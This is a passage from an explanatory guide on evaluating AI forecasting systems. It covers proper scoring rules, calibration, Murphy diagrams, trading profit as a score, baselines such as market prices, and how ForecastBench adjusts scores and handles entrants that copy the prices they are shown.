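The reason to give one region of a distribution more weight is that users care about it. Weighting the tail does not necessarily make it easier to show that one forecaster is better. When Lerch and colleagues compared the correct distribution with a slightly wrong one, tests based on the ordinary logarithmic score usually detected the difference at least as well as tests based on weighted scores. The ordinary score did much better when the weighted region was far out in the tail.

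### When to use a single threshold

A single threshold is the right choice when a decision depends on it. If a contract pays out when inflation exceeds 3%, its holder receives the same amount at 3.1% as at 9%, and only needs an accurate probability of exceeding 3%. CRPS would also count errors at thresholds that don't affect the holder. If a health department opens an extra ward whenever measles cases exceed 100, A's forecast was more useful to it than B's, although B's CRPS was about a third of A's. The evaluator can also use the threshold in the contract or the department's plan, which was fixed before the outcome.

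For thresholds that are very rarely exceeded, the Brier score barely separates a system that forecasts 0.1% from one that forecasts 4%, even though the second probability is 40 times as high. Lee and colleagues point out that if the true probability is at most 5%, any forecast between 0 and 5% has an expected Brier score within 0.0025 of the best possible. They therefore used a logarithmic score for these questions.

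If users face several decisions, the evaluator can list the thresholds and give each a fixed weight, which is a simple form of threshold-weighted CRPS. If there is no particular decision, ordinary CRPS is a sensible default, provided the evaluator asks the system for quantiles far enough out. Five quantiles that stop at the p90 don't show how the system divides the 10% of its probability above that point, so an evaluator who cares about rare disasters should also ask for the p95 and p99.

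## Choosing the scoring rule

After settling the questions, horizons and thresholds, an evaluator must choose a rule for turning each probability and its outcome into a score. The rule should not let a system improve its expected score by reporting a probability other than its own estimate. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Glenn Brier as the first to look for such a rule, in 1950.

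A score is proper if reporting the true belief gives the best expected result, whatever that belief is. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a worse result. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a paper on a benchmark for AI forecasters, show in a short proof that the Brier score is strictly proper. If an event has probability q and the system reports p, then

expected Brier score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
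= p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The reported probability does not affect the second term, and the first term is zero only when p = q. A system that believes 0.7 but reports 0.8 therefore has an expected score 0.01 higher than if it had reported 0.7.

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, or log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the system gave to the actual outcome. It is also strictly proper. If an event has probability q and the system reports p, the expected log loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope is zero only where q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which means p = q. A system that gave 0.9 to an event that happened scores 0.11, one that gave 0.5 scores 0.69, and one that gave 0.01 scores 4.6. If it gave 0, the log loss is infinite, and the system's average stays infinite however well it forecasts later events.

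Evaluators usually avoid infinite log loss by setting a floor on probabilities. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a benchmark that reports both the Brier score and log loss, treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, which limits the log loss on any question to 6.9. If a system assigns a probability of one in a million to an event that then happens, its log loss is 13.8 without the floor and 6.9 with it, a difference of 0.069 in the average over 100 questions. That difference can easily change a ranking, so the floor belongs in the grading rules.

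The Brier score comes in two versions. Some papers sum the squared errors over all possible answers, so "yes" and "no" both count, and an uninformed forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. *Forecast-Dojo* uses this version, in which a forecaster who spreads its probability evenly over K options scores 1 − 1/K. A reader who compares scores from two papers without checking the version could be off by a factor of two.

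### Hit rate and absolute error

Yang and colleagues use two imaginary forecasters to show what is wrong with the hit rate. An event has a 60% chance of happening. Alice says 0.6, which is exactly right, and Bob says 1. Both forecasts are above 0.5, so both count as "yes" and will be right 60% of the time. The table adds two scores to the two that Yang and colleagues compare.

| Expected score | Alice (0.6) | Bob (1.0) | Better |
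|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 60% | Tie |
| Absolute error | 0.48 | 0.40 | Bob |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.40 | Alice |
| Log loss | 0.67 | Infinite | Alice |

The hit rate is proper, since Alice loses nothing by being honest, but it is not strictly proper, because any other number above 0.5 would have scored just as well. Absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome, is not proper. If the true probability is q, a report of f has an expected absolute error of q + f(1 − 2q). This is a straight line in f, so the best report is 1 if q is above one half and 0 if it is below. An evaluator who averages absolute errors because they are easier to explain than squared ones therefore rewards systems for false certainty.

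### Why calibration is not enough

A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, the evaluator sorts the forecasts by probability into bins, typically ten of equal width, and finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.

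Calibration alone can't identify a good forecaster. Suppose 40 of 100 events happen. System C forecasts 0.4 every time. System D forecasts 0.8 for 50 events, of which 35 happen, and 0.2 for the other 50, of which 5 happen. C has a calibration error of 0, although its forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. D's forecasts do, which makes them more useful, but its calibration error is 0.10 because they are 10 percentage points too high in both groups. D has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.16 compared with 0.24 for C.

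Allan Murphy's decomposition of 1973 explains the difference. With b for the base rate, and fₖ and oₖ for the forecast and the share of events that happened in bin k, which holds nₖ of the N questions,

Brier score = b(1 − b) + (1/N) × Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) × Σ nₖ(oₖ − b)²

The first term, uncertainty, depends only on the questions. The second, reliability, is the penalty for poor calibration. The third, resolution, is the credit for separating likely events from unlikely ones. The terms are 0.24 + 0 − 0 for C and 0.24 + 0.01 − 0.09 for D. The formula is exact only if all forecasts in a bin are the same. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use the decomposition to distinguish well-calibrated AI agents from agents that stay close to the market price and fail mainly through weak resolution.

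The same conflict occurs with real systems. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Meta's Llama-4-Scout had a lower calibration error than the market price (0.060 against 0.069) but a much worse Brier score (0.219 against 0.187). *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a study of combined language-model forecasts, uses both measures and also warns that a lower calibration error need not mean a lower Brier score. Paleka and colleagues add that calibration can penalise useful forecasting, as it does with D.

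The calibration error also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a system forecasts 0.52 for a group of questions, 58% of which resolve "yes", and 0.58 for an equally large group, 52% of which do. With ten bins, both groups fall into the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, the errors cancel, and the calibration error is zero. With twenty bins, it is 0.06. Calibration should not decide a ranking, but it is still worth reporting because someone who acts on a 5% forecast needs to know whether such events happen 5% of the time.

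### Naming the score before asking for the forecast

A more basic reason to choose the score first is that, for numerical forecasts, the score determines which number a system should report. Suppose two systems hold the same beliefs about next month's measles cases: a 60% chance of 10 cases, a 30% chance of 20 and a 10% chance of 100. Asked for its best single number, one reports the mean, 22, and the other reports the median, 10. The mean has the lower expected squared error (696 versus 840), but the median has the lower expected absolute error (12 versus 15.6). An evaluator who picks the score afterwards is therefore also deciding whether the systems should have reported the mean or the median.

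In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset's value to show how badly the choice of scoring rule can go wrong. The "statistician" knew the process that generated the values and forecast the true mean each day. The "optimist" always forecast 5, and the "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. Lower scores are better.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error as a share of the outcome | Error as a share of the forecast |
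|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |

The statistician is clearly the only forecaster with any skill, but wins on just one of the four scores. The values were usually small and occasionally very large, so the median was less than half the mean. Absolute error rewards forecasting the median, and a constant forecast of 0.05 happened to score slightly better on it than the mean. Dividing absolute error by the outcome gives a percentage error that rewards forecasts close to zero, a stronger form of the bias that comes from dividing CRPS by the outcome. This percentage error was the most widely used measure in three of the four business surveys that Gneiting cites.

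Gneiting then added a fourth forecaster, "Mr. Bayes", who had the same knowledge as the statistician but also knew which score would be used. Mr. Bayes changed his forecast to suit each score and had the lowest error on all of them, tying with the statistician on squared error.

Gneiting concludes that an evaluator must tell forecasters beforehand either the score or the quantity wanted, such as the mean, the median or the 90th percentile. If the evaluator names the quantity, the score must reward it. Squared error works for the mean, absolute error for the median and pinball loss for other quantiles. Some quantities have no suitable score, such as conditional value-at-risk, a bank's average loss in its worst cases. An evaluator can use several scores together if they all reward the same quantity. Otherwise, forecasters should be free to submit a different number for each score. Gneiting's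 example of what to avoid is a US Census Bureau plan to judge its population estimates by five measures, including squared error and percentage error, because no estimate could be best on both.

For yes-or-no questions, asking for a probability already specifies the quantity to forecast, because the probability of an event is the mean of an outcome coded 0 or 1. The median of such an outcome is itself 0 or 1, which is why absolute error rewards Bob. If the score is strictly proper, an honest system needs no further instruction. The evaluator still has to choose among the strictly proper scores, and that choice can change which system wins.

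### When proper scores disagree

Suppose 97 of 100 events happen. One system says 0.999 every time and another says 0.93.

| Forecast on every question | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.030 | 0.21 |
| 0.93 | 0.031 | 0.15 |
| 0.97 (the true rate) | 0.029 | 0.13 |

When the true rate is 0.97, a system that forecasts 0.999 does slightly better on the Brier score than one that forecasts 0.93, but clearly worse on log loss. Both scores are strictly proper, so forecasting the true rate gives the best expected score. They differ in how they measure distance from that rate. The Brier score depends on the size of the difference, which is 0.029 for the first system and 0.04 for the second. Log loss is more sensitive to ratios. The first system gave "no" a 0.1% chance when it happened 3% of the time, which is thirty times too low, while the second gave it 7%, a little over twice the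 true rate.

Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and that this is unavoidable, so collecting more questions does not settle such disagreements. The evaluator therefore has to choose a score that fits how the forecasts will be used, before knowing which system each score favours.

### Murphy diagrams

*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) offers a way to see how much the choice of scoring rule matters. It starts with a user who must decide whether to act on a forecast, such as a council deciding whether to grit the roads. The council grits if the probability of frost is above some threshold θ. Gritting when there is no frost incurs a loss of θ, failing to grit before a frost incurs a loss of 1 − θ, and a correct decision incurs no loss. With θ = 0.2, failing to grit before a frost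 is four times as bad as gritting unnecessarily, so the council grits even when the probability of frost is fairly low.

Under minor technical conditions, every proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted sum of these simple losses over all thresholds θ. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Log loss uses the weight 1 / (θ(1 − θ)), which is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99. Choosing a proper score therefore means choosing which users matter most. Log loss puts far more weight on users who act only when the event is nearly certain, and on users who act unless it is nearly certain not to happen.

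A Murphy diagram plots each forecaster's average loss against the decision threshold θ. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster does at least as well under every proper score, so the choice of score cannot reverse the ranking. If the curves cross, each forecaster wins under some proper score. In the example with 97 events, the two systems lead to the same decisions at every threshold below 0.93. Between 0.93 and 0.97, the user does better with the system that forecasts 0.999. Between 0.97 and 0.999, the user does better with the one that forecasts 0.93. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally and favours the 0.999 system, whose advantage is larger under equal weights. Log loss gives steeply increasing weight to thresholds near 1, so it favours the 0.93 system.

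It can be rare for one forecaster to do at least as well as another at every threshold. Ehm and colleagues drew the diagram for ten artificial forecasters who had each answered 21 questions, and this happened in only 3 of the 45 pairs. They also compared real recession forecasts over 186 quarters from a survey of professional economists and from a statistical model based on the gap between long and short interest rates. The economists scored better at every threshold, although the difference was statistically clear only at low thresholds. The economists could also see news from the current quarter that the model did not use, which gave them an advantage.

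The diagram is easy to compute. To establish whether one forecaster wins at every threshold on a finished set of yes-or-no forecasts, it is enough to check the thresholds equal to the stated probabilities and the values just below them. But winning at every threshold in a small sample can still be luck, and Ehm and colleagues explain that the method does not seem to extend to questions with three or more possible answers.

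### What happens when a model trains on the score

Developers who know the scoring rule can train their systems to do well on it, so the evaluator's choice of rule may affect the forecasts. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues tested this in August 2026 in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained five versions of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on the same 7,076 resolved questions from the news, using a different strictly proper scoring rule as the reward for each. They then took five forecasts from each version on each of 965 other questions.

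The scoring rules included the Brier score, log loss, the spherical score and two scores from the beta family. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast probability of the event. The beta scores assign weights to the thresholds used in a Murphy diagram. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low thresholds, and Beta(8,8) puts most of its weight on thresholds near 0.5.

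| Score used as the reward | Brier score | Log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.519 | 0.057 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.513 | 0.043 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 0.045 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 0.054 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 0.095 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 0.110 |

The models trained on the Brier score and on log loss each scored best on the rule they were trained on, but their Brier scores differed by only 0.0005. Turtel and colleagues ran most versions only once. When they repeated these two with three random seeds each, small differences in the overall scores depended on the seed. The type of error still differed between the two models. The log-trained model's forecasts had less random variation, while the Brier-trained model made better use of relevant information.

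Training on either common score therefore produces about the same accuracy, and a developer gains little by matching the reward to the evaluator's score. Beta(8,8) is the exception, because training on it improved the Brier score by 0.013 but barely changed log loss. A report on that model could describe substantial progress or almost none, depending on which score it used. Turtel and colleagues caution that they used one model, one dataset and the same training settings for every reward, and that some versions wrote about seven times as much text as others during training.

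### The Brier Index

The Forecasting Research Institute now leads its ForecastBench leaderboard with the Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score that Kučinskas and colleagues designed to be easier to read:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

On the index, a perfect forecaster gets 100%, and one who always says 0.5 gets 50%. The superforecasters' Brier score of 0.086 becomes 70.6%. Kučinskas and colleagues first called the index strictly proper, reasoning that it always rises when the Brier score falls. Readers objected, and the team withdrew the claim in an addendum on 5 March 2026.

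The readers were right, as an example with one question shows. The square root of one squared error is the absolute error, so the index is 100% minus the distance between forecast and outcome. Suppose a system believes an event has a 70% chance. If it reports 0.7, it gets 70 when the event happens and 30 when it does not, for an expected index of 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58. If it exaggerates and reports 1, it gets 100 or 0, for an expected index of 70, which is 12 points higher.

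The problem shrinks quickly as questions are added. The index takes the square root after averaging, and the average of many independent squared errors stays close to its expected value. Over such a narrow range the square root is almost linear, and linear rescaling does not change the best report. With N independent questions that each have a 70% chance, the best report is roughly 0.7 + 0.2/N once N is more than a few, or about 0.72 for ten questions and 0.702 for a hundred. If the questions were not independent because a single election decided all of them, a hundred would behave like one, and the best report would again be 1.

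For forecasts that already exist, the index and the Brier score always give the same ranking, because one falls whenever the other rises. The leaderboard order therefore did not change, although a straight-line projection of when AI would match superforecasters did. The rankings match only if the evaluator averages the Brier scores across questions before taking the square root. On a long run of events like Alice and Bob's, averaging first gives Alice an index of 51% and Bob 37%. Computing an index for each question and then averaging gives Alice 52% and Bob 60%. Kučinskas and colleagues warn that this second method is equivalent to scoring by absolute error.

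Prizes can also remove the incentive for honest forecasts that a proper score creates. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found that Good Judgment Open's score was not proper, and that Metaculus tournaments encouraged people to distort their probabilities because the tournaments paid only the top few places. Someone who wants to come first needs an unusually good score, and can improve the chance of getting one by making riskier forecasts, even if these worsen their average score. An evaluator who pays or promotes only the winner creates this incentive even with a strictly proper score.

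### Trading profit as a score

Some benchmarks have AI systems trade on prediction markets instead of using a scoring rule. The case for this is that money is easy to understand and that a system earns nothing by copying the market. *Prediction Arena* (2026), which runs models as autonomous traders, argues that profitable trading requires accurate prediction, because a trader has to find events that the market has mispriced.

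A forecaster can make money even when it is less accurate than the market. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* An event has a 60% chance, the market price is 0.50 and the forecaster says 0.9. The forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.33, worse than the market's 0.25, but each "yes" contract it buys for 50 cents pays 60 cents on average.

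A forecaster can also be more accurate than the market and still lose money. In another of their examples, the true chances of three outcomes are 10%, 10% and 80%. Market prices imply 80%, 10% and 10%, while a forecaster predicts 64%, 32% and 4%, which is slightly closer to the true chances overall. If the forecaster spreads $1 over the three contracts in proportion to its own probabilities, as the Kelly criterion (a standard betting formula) recommends, it loses 28 cents on average.

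Gu and colleagues also prove that a forecaster who beats the market on a given proper score can make an expected profit by matching its bets to that score, as long as the market is liquid enough. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no contract, this means buying 2(p − m) contracts, where p is the forecast and m the market price, and selling if the number is negative. If the true probability is q, the expected profit before trading costs is

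2(p − m)(q − m) = (market's expected Brier score − forecaster's) + (p − m)²

The first part is the forecaster's lead in accuracy. The second is never negative and grows with the forecaster's disagreement with the market. In the example with a 60% event, the forecaster who says 0.9 trails the market by 0.08, but the second part is 0.16, so its profit is 0.08. A perfect forecaster, who says 0.6, earns only 0.02 because it bets less. Profit can't replace a proper score, because with this betting rule the exaggerated forecast earns four times as much as the correct one.

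The formula is still useful for turning accuracy into profit. Across thousands of AI forecasts, Gu and colleagues found that only bets matched to a proper score did this reliably. They also traded with real money for a month on Kalshi, where one of them works, and call the results encouraging but preliminary.

Results in real markets also depend on where and how a system trades. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, who run a rival benchmark, object that profit reflects timing, bet size and risk tolerance as well as forecasting accuracy. They note that the models in *Prediction Arena* lost between 16% and 30.8% on Kalshi but only 1.1% on average on another platform, Polymarket. However, *Prediction Arena* gave the models a curated list of markets on Kalshi and had them find their own on Polymarket.

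Yang and colleagues used a fixed betting rule instead, which removes differences in timing and bet size. They bet $1 on each market, on the side that looked cheaper given the model's forecast. None of the five models they highlight broke even. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the best Brier score and the highest average return, at 94 cents per $1 bet. xAI's Grok-4 was second on the Brier score but fourth on returns, at 86 cents. Claude Sonnet 4 was third on the Brier score and second on returns, at 91 cents, but its margin of error was 10 cents either way, so the order on returns is very uncertain.

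In other cases profit and accuracy agree. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), a study of US election forecasts, ran a profitability test alongside the Brier score. For the national race and the battleground states, both measures ranked exchanges first, bookmakers second and poll-based models last. In the Senate races and the full set of states, returns were close to zero because the models mostly agreed with the market and the simulated trader bet little. The study attributes one apparent profit to an exchange's rules, which kept some contracts below their maximum price of $1.00, rather than to better forecasting. A profit figure is useful to someone who intends to trade, provided the evaluator fixes the betting rule, the fees and the market beforehand, but it adds little to a proper score when comparing how well systems forecast.

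### One primary score and a few others

An evaluation should have one primary score, which decides the headline result. For yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is the best default. It is strictly proper, one badly wrong forecast can't dominate it, and most published results on AI forecasting use it. The equivalent for numerical questions is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Log loss is a better primary score when the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters to users, as with rare disasters, but it is more sensitive to wrongly recorded outcomes.

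Ehm and colleagues acknowledge that a single score does not suit every evaluation. A national weather service has too many users for anyone to know all their costs, and researchers developing a general method may have no particular user in mind. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), a paper on a self-improving forecasting system, reports four measures and explains what each adds. Accuracy is how often the option the system rated most likely was right, and the Brier score also reflects how confident the forecasts were. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, and calibration error compares confidence with how often the system was right.

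Several scores also give an evaluator several chances to find a flattering result. Naming the primary score beforehand, and publishing the others whatever they turn out to be, keeps the extra information without that freedom. For a set of yes-or-no questions, the rule could read:

| Part of the rule | Wording |
|---|---|
| Primary score | Average Brier score over all scored questions, on the scale where always answering 0.5 gives 0.25 |
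| Secondary score | Average log loss, natural logarithm, with probabilities limited to the range 0.001 to 0.999 |
| Diagnostics | Reliability and resolution from the Murphy decomposition, in ten bins of equal width |
| Rescaling | Any index for general readers uses the final average, never single questions |
| Disagreement | If the primary and secondary scores favour different systems, the summary reports both results and includes a Murphy diagram |

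The hit rate can go in a footnote for readers who expect it. Trading profit belongs in the table only if someone will trade on the forecasts. In that case, the betting rule needs to be defined as fully as the scores.

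## Choosing the baseline the system must beat

Suppose 10 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 10% every time, without reading the questions, gets a Brier score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. A system that scores 0.08 on the same questions does far better than a forecaster who always says 50% and scores 0.25, but only slightly better than the one who always says 10%. If half the events had happened, the best constant forecast would have scored 0.25, and 0.08 would be an excellent result.

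The Brier skill score expresses the comparison as one number:

Brier skill score = 1 − (system's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

The skill score is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one that matches the baseline, and negative for one that does worse. The system that scored 0.08 has a skill score of 0.11 against the constant 10% forecast and 0.68 against the constant 50% forecast, so readers need to know the baseline to interpret the figure.

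The evaluator has to average the system's and the baseline's Brier scores across all questions before dividing one by the other. Suppose the baseline is a market price of 10%, and the system also believes the event has a 10% chance. If the evaluator divides question by question, the system's squared error is divided by 0.81 when the event happens and by 0.01 when it doesn't. The system would then do best by reporting about 0.1% instead of 10%. Subtracting the baseline's score instead of dividing by it avoids this problem.

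Metaculus compares forecasters with each other, using the logarithm of the probability that each gave to the actual outcome:

peer score = 100 × (ln p − average of ln pⱼ over the other forecasters)

If a forecaster gives 0.8 to an event that happens and three others give 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the first has a peer score of +21. If the other three had all said 0.9, the same forecast would have scored −12. Peer scores from tournaments with different entrants are therefore hard to compare. The scores of Metaculus' bot team against its professionals are peer scores with a single opponent. On yes-or-no questions, the bots' score of −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 means that they typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did. Their score of −0.26 in summer 2026 means that they gave it 99.7% as much. *Forecast-Dojo* calculates the same kind of difference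 with the market price as the only opponent.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint with no named author, points out that if all systems answer the same questions, subtracting a baseline's score from each system's score can't change their order. But the choice of baseline determines whether even the leading system has shown any skill.

### Base rates and last values

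*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, September 2026) used the base rate as its reference. It tested six language models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without search or any information beyond the question. On the roughly 1,500 questions that resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards, a constant forecast at the base rate scored 0.216. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, for skill scores of roughly 0.11 to 0.15. The smaller of two Qwen models scored 0.234, which is better than always saying 50% but significantly worse than the base rate.

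Li and colleagues conclude that leading models barely beat the base rate, although they expect search would help. They meant the later questions to postdate every model's training, but they set the boundary by the earliest Claude cutoff. Their table shows that the other three Claude models had training data from after 30 June 2025. Memorized outcomes probably don't explain the lead over the base rate, because Opus 4.1 had the earliest cutoff and the best score.

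The base rate came from the same outcomes that were being scored, so no forecaster could have known it beforehand. This made the baseline harder to beat, because no other constant forecast could have scored better. Its score of 0.216 implies that the outcomes split about 32% to 68%. If the baseline had instead used a rate from earlier questions that was off by 8 percentage points, it would have scored 0.08² ≈ 0.006 worse, or 0.222, and the Claude models' leads would have been about a fifth to a quarter larger.

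An evaluator can avoid hindsight by taking the base rate from earlier questions of the same kind, but has to decide in advance which questions count as the same kind. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.126 on weather questions and 0.195 on sports. That could mean it is better at forecasting weather, or only that the weather questions had more lopsided outcomes. A separate base rate for each category would help distinguish these explanations.

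For numerical forecasts, the simplest baseline is the last value published before the forecast. In the March inflation example, February's 2.4% missed the outcome by 0.9 points, while economists' median expectation missed it by 0.1. A system that forecast 3.0% would have missed by 0.3, which beats the February figure but not the economists' median.

For many yes-or-no questions, the equivalent baseline is a forecast that nothing will change. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, give the example of a ForecastBench question about whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record in a month's time. Answering "almost certainly" takes no skill, but it looks impressive compared with a constant forecast of 50%. For forecasts of direction, the equivalent baseline is to always predict a rise.

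### Which market price

A market price is usually harder to beat than a base rate, because traders can use both the base rate and the latest news. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that about 69% of Polymarket users lose money, which suggests a system that only matches the price may already forecast better than most traders there.

If the baseline is a market price, the evaluator has to specify when that price is taken. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared 15 models with prices on the prediction market Manifold for 208 questions. The final price reflected news up to the moment of resolution, which the models could not have known, so the study treats it as an upper bound on the crowd's accuracy. The study also used the last price before each model's training cutoff. This is fairer to each model, but a model with a later cutoff is compared with a price that reflects more news, so evaluators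 can't rank the models by how much they beat their own baselines.

For systems that can search, the natural baseline is the market price at the moment of the forecast. Wang and colleagues used the price from about one minute before their cutoff. With search, the six leading models finished between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it on the Brier Index, where higher is better. Without search, every model finished below the market, by 1.8 to 10.8 points. Tao and colleagues used the latest price at or before each forecast. They also compared the models with the price when data collection began. That baseline is easier to beat for later forecasts, because the models have newer information than the price reflects.

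The evaluator must also decide whether to show the system the price. *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a study of training models to search, found that when models could see the price, their forecasts all converged on it but didn't reliably beat it. Its main comparison therefore hides the price. Showing the price is reasonable if users will have it too, but the result to report is then how much the system improves on it.

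A system can score worse than the market price and still have information that traders lack. Gu and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who says 90% when the market price is 50% and the true chance is 60%. Moving the price a quarter of the way towards the forecast gives 60%. An evaluator can estimate the best weight for the forecast from past questions and test the blend on new ones. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* looked for such information in 25 ForecastBench rounds. It found almost none in leading models and about ten times as much in superforecasters' forecasts, which were available for only one round. According to the preprint, estimates of this weight are too noisy to rank systems.

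### Copying the price on ForecastBench

ForecastBench's organisers prepare each question set and record the market prices ten days before forecasts are due, which leaves time for a human survey. Entrants in its tournament see those prices. Bastani and colleagues reported in 2025 that several models copied them. The forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

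In August 2026, Dominus, a pseudonymous forum author, compared all entrants with the market using 423,396 resolved forecasts, and published the code. Dominus subtracted the market price's squared error from each forecast's squared error. For each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, Dominus then randomly resampled the questions 2,000 times to get a 95% interval for the average difference.

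To allow for the number of tests, Dominus applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false discoveries to 5% of those reported. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k × 0.05/527, and counts the first k results as significant. It found 442 entries significantly worse than the market and none significantly better. The two closest to being significantly better were Cassi AI's system, ahead by 0.0220 (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' median, ahead by 0.0173 (p = 0.017). For only one entry to pass, its p-value would have had to be below 0.0001. The smallest possible value with 2,000 redraws is 0.0005, so no entry could have passed alone, but both of these p-values were far above the threshold anyway.

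Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price that entrants were shown, but the method uses ForecastBench's adjusted score, which subtracts the error of a later price, from the day forecasts were due. The later price was more accurate by 0.0076, so some of the 442 may have been no worse than the price they saw. If the same difference applies to the questions that Cassi's system and the superforecasters answered, their leads over the price shown were about 0.030 and 0.025. The finding that no entry demonstrably beat the market therefore applies only to the later price, which is still a sensible baseline for systems that can look up the current price.

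Dominus also calculated what an entrant would score by submitting each price unchanged.

| Forecast, August 2026 | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, price hidden | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, price shown | 68.1 |
| Price shown, submitted unchanged | 70.9 |
| Price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

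Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 (75%) scored no better than the price shown, although Dominus did not test these differences for significance. The benchmark's own models improved greatly when given the price, but submitting the price unchanged would have scored better still.

The benchmark's documents support much of this account. Bastani and colleagues confirm that tournament models receive a price that is usually about ten days old, and that the adjustment for market questions uses the market's Brier score. Dominus's formula reproduces the superforecasters' published index of 75.6, but the 527 test results come from Dominus's own analysis.

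Dominus considers it fair to read the p-values for Cassi and the superforecasters without correcting for multiple comparisons, because other people had already singled them out. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human reference from the start. But the Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi's system because it led the leaderboard, which is based on largely the same outcomes as the p-value. The p-value for Cassi's system therefore needs some correction for the number of competing systems.

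Dominus cautions that a forecast close to the price wasn't necessarily copied from it. About half the market questions had prices within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100%, where independent forecasters are likely to agree with the market. External entrants also don't publish what information their systems received. The superforecasters saw prices too, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

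### Comparing new systems with old human forecasts

Karger and colleagues planned to survey human forecasters periodically. But the superforecasters' scores on ForecastBench still come from one round, in which 39 of them answered questions on 21 July 2024. Newer systems have answered different questions, so the institute adjusts every score for difficulty:

adjusted score = average of (squared error − difficulty of the question)

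For a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the due date. On the 57 market questions from the human round that have resolved, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173. The leaderboard then adds the average difficulty of all market questions and converts the result to the Brier Index, so the published figure can change even when the forecasts don't.

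Questions built from databases have no market price. For these, the institute uses a two-way fixed-effects model, which treats each squared error as the sum of a term for the forecaster, a term for the question and random noise. Forecasters who answered both old and new questions make the two sets comparable. Suppose superforecasters scored 0.08 on a set from 2024 and an older model scored 0.13. On a set from 2026, the older model scores 0.18 and a new system 0.14. Because the older model's score rose by 0.05, the second set is estimated to be 0.05 harder, and the new system's score is lowered to 0.09. That puts it 0.01 behind the superforecasters instead of 0.06.

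This assumes that the older model was equally good both times. If 0.02 of its decline came from outdated training data, the new system's score should be 0.11. To limit this bias, the institute stops using a model to estimate difficulty once it is more than a year past its training cutoff, according to Dominus. But systems from 2026 then have to be compared with the superforecasters through several generations of models, and errors can build up across the generations. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, already had no questions in common with the superforecasters.

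The adjustment for market questions has a different weakness. Forecasters tend to do better relative to the market on questions that the market finds hard, so a set with more of those questions improves their adjusted scores. Dominus estimated that this made little difference to the superforecasters, whose score would change only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. Dominus also reports that in the institute's simulations, the adjusted rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ones, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for unadjusted Brier scores.

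Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, objects that the institute is comparing improving AI systems with two-year-old forecasts by people who worked largely alone and rarely updated them. It adds that these forecasters had too many questions and too little time, and that only about eight of them answered each question, while even Good Judgment's basic service uses at least 16. It also argues that database questions have become easier for AI developers, who now know the sources and can train for them.

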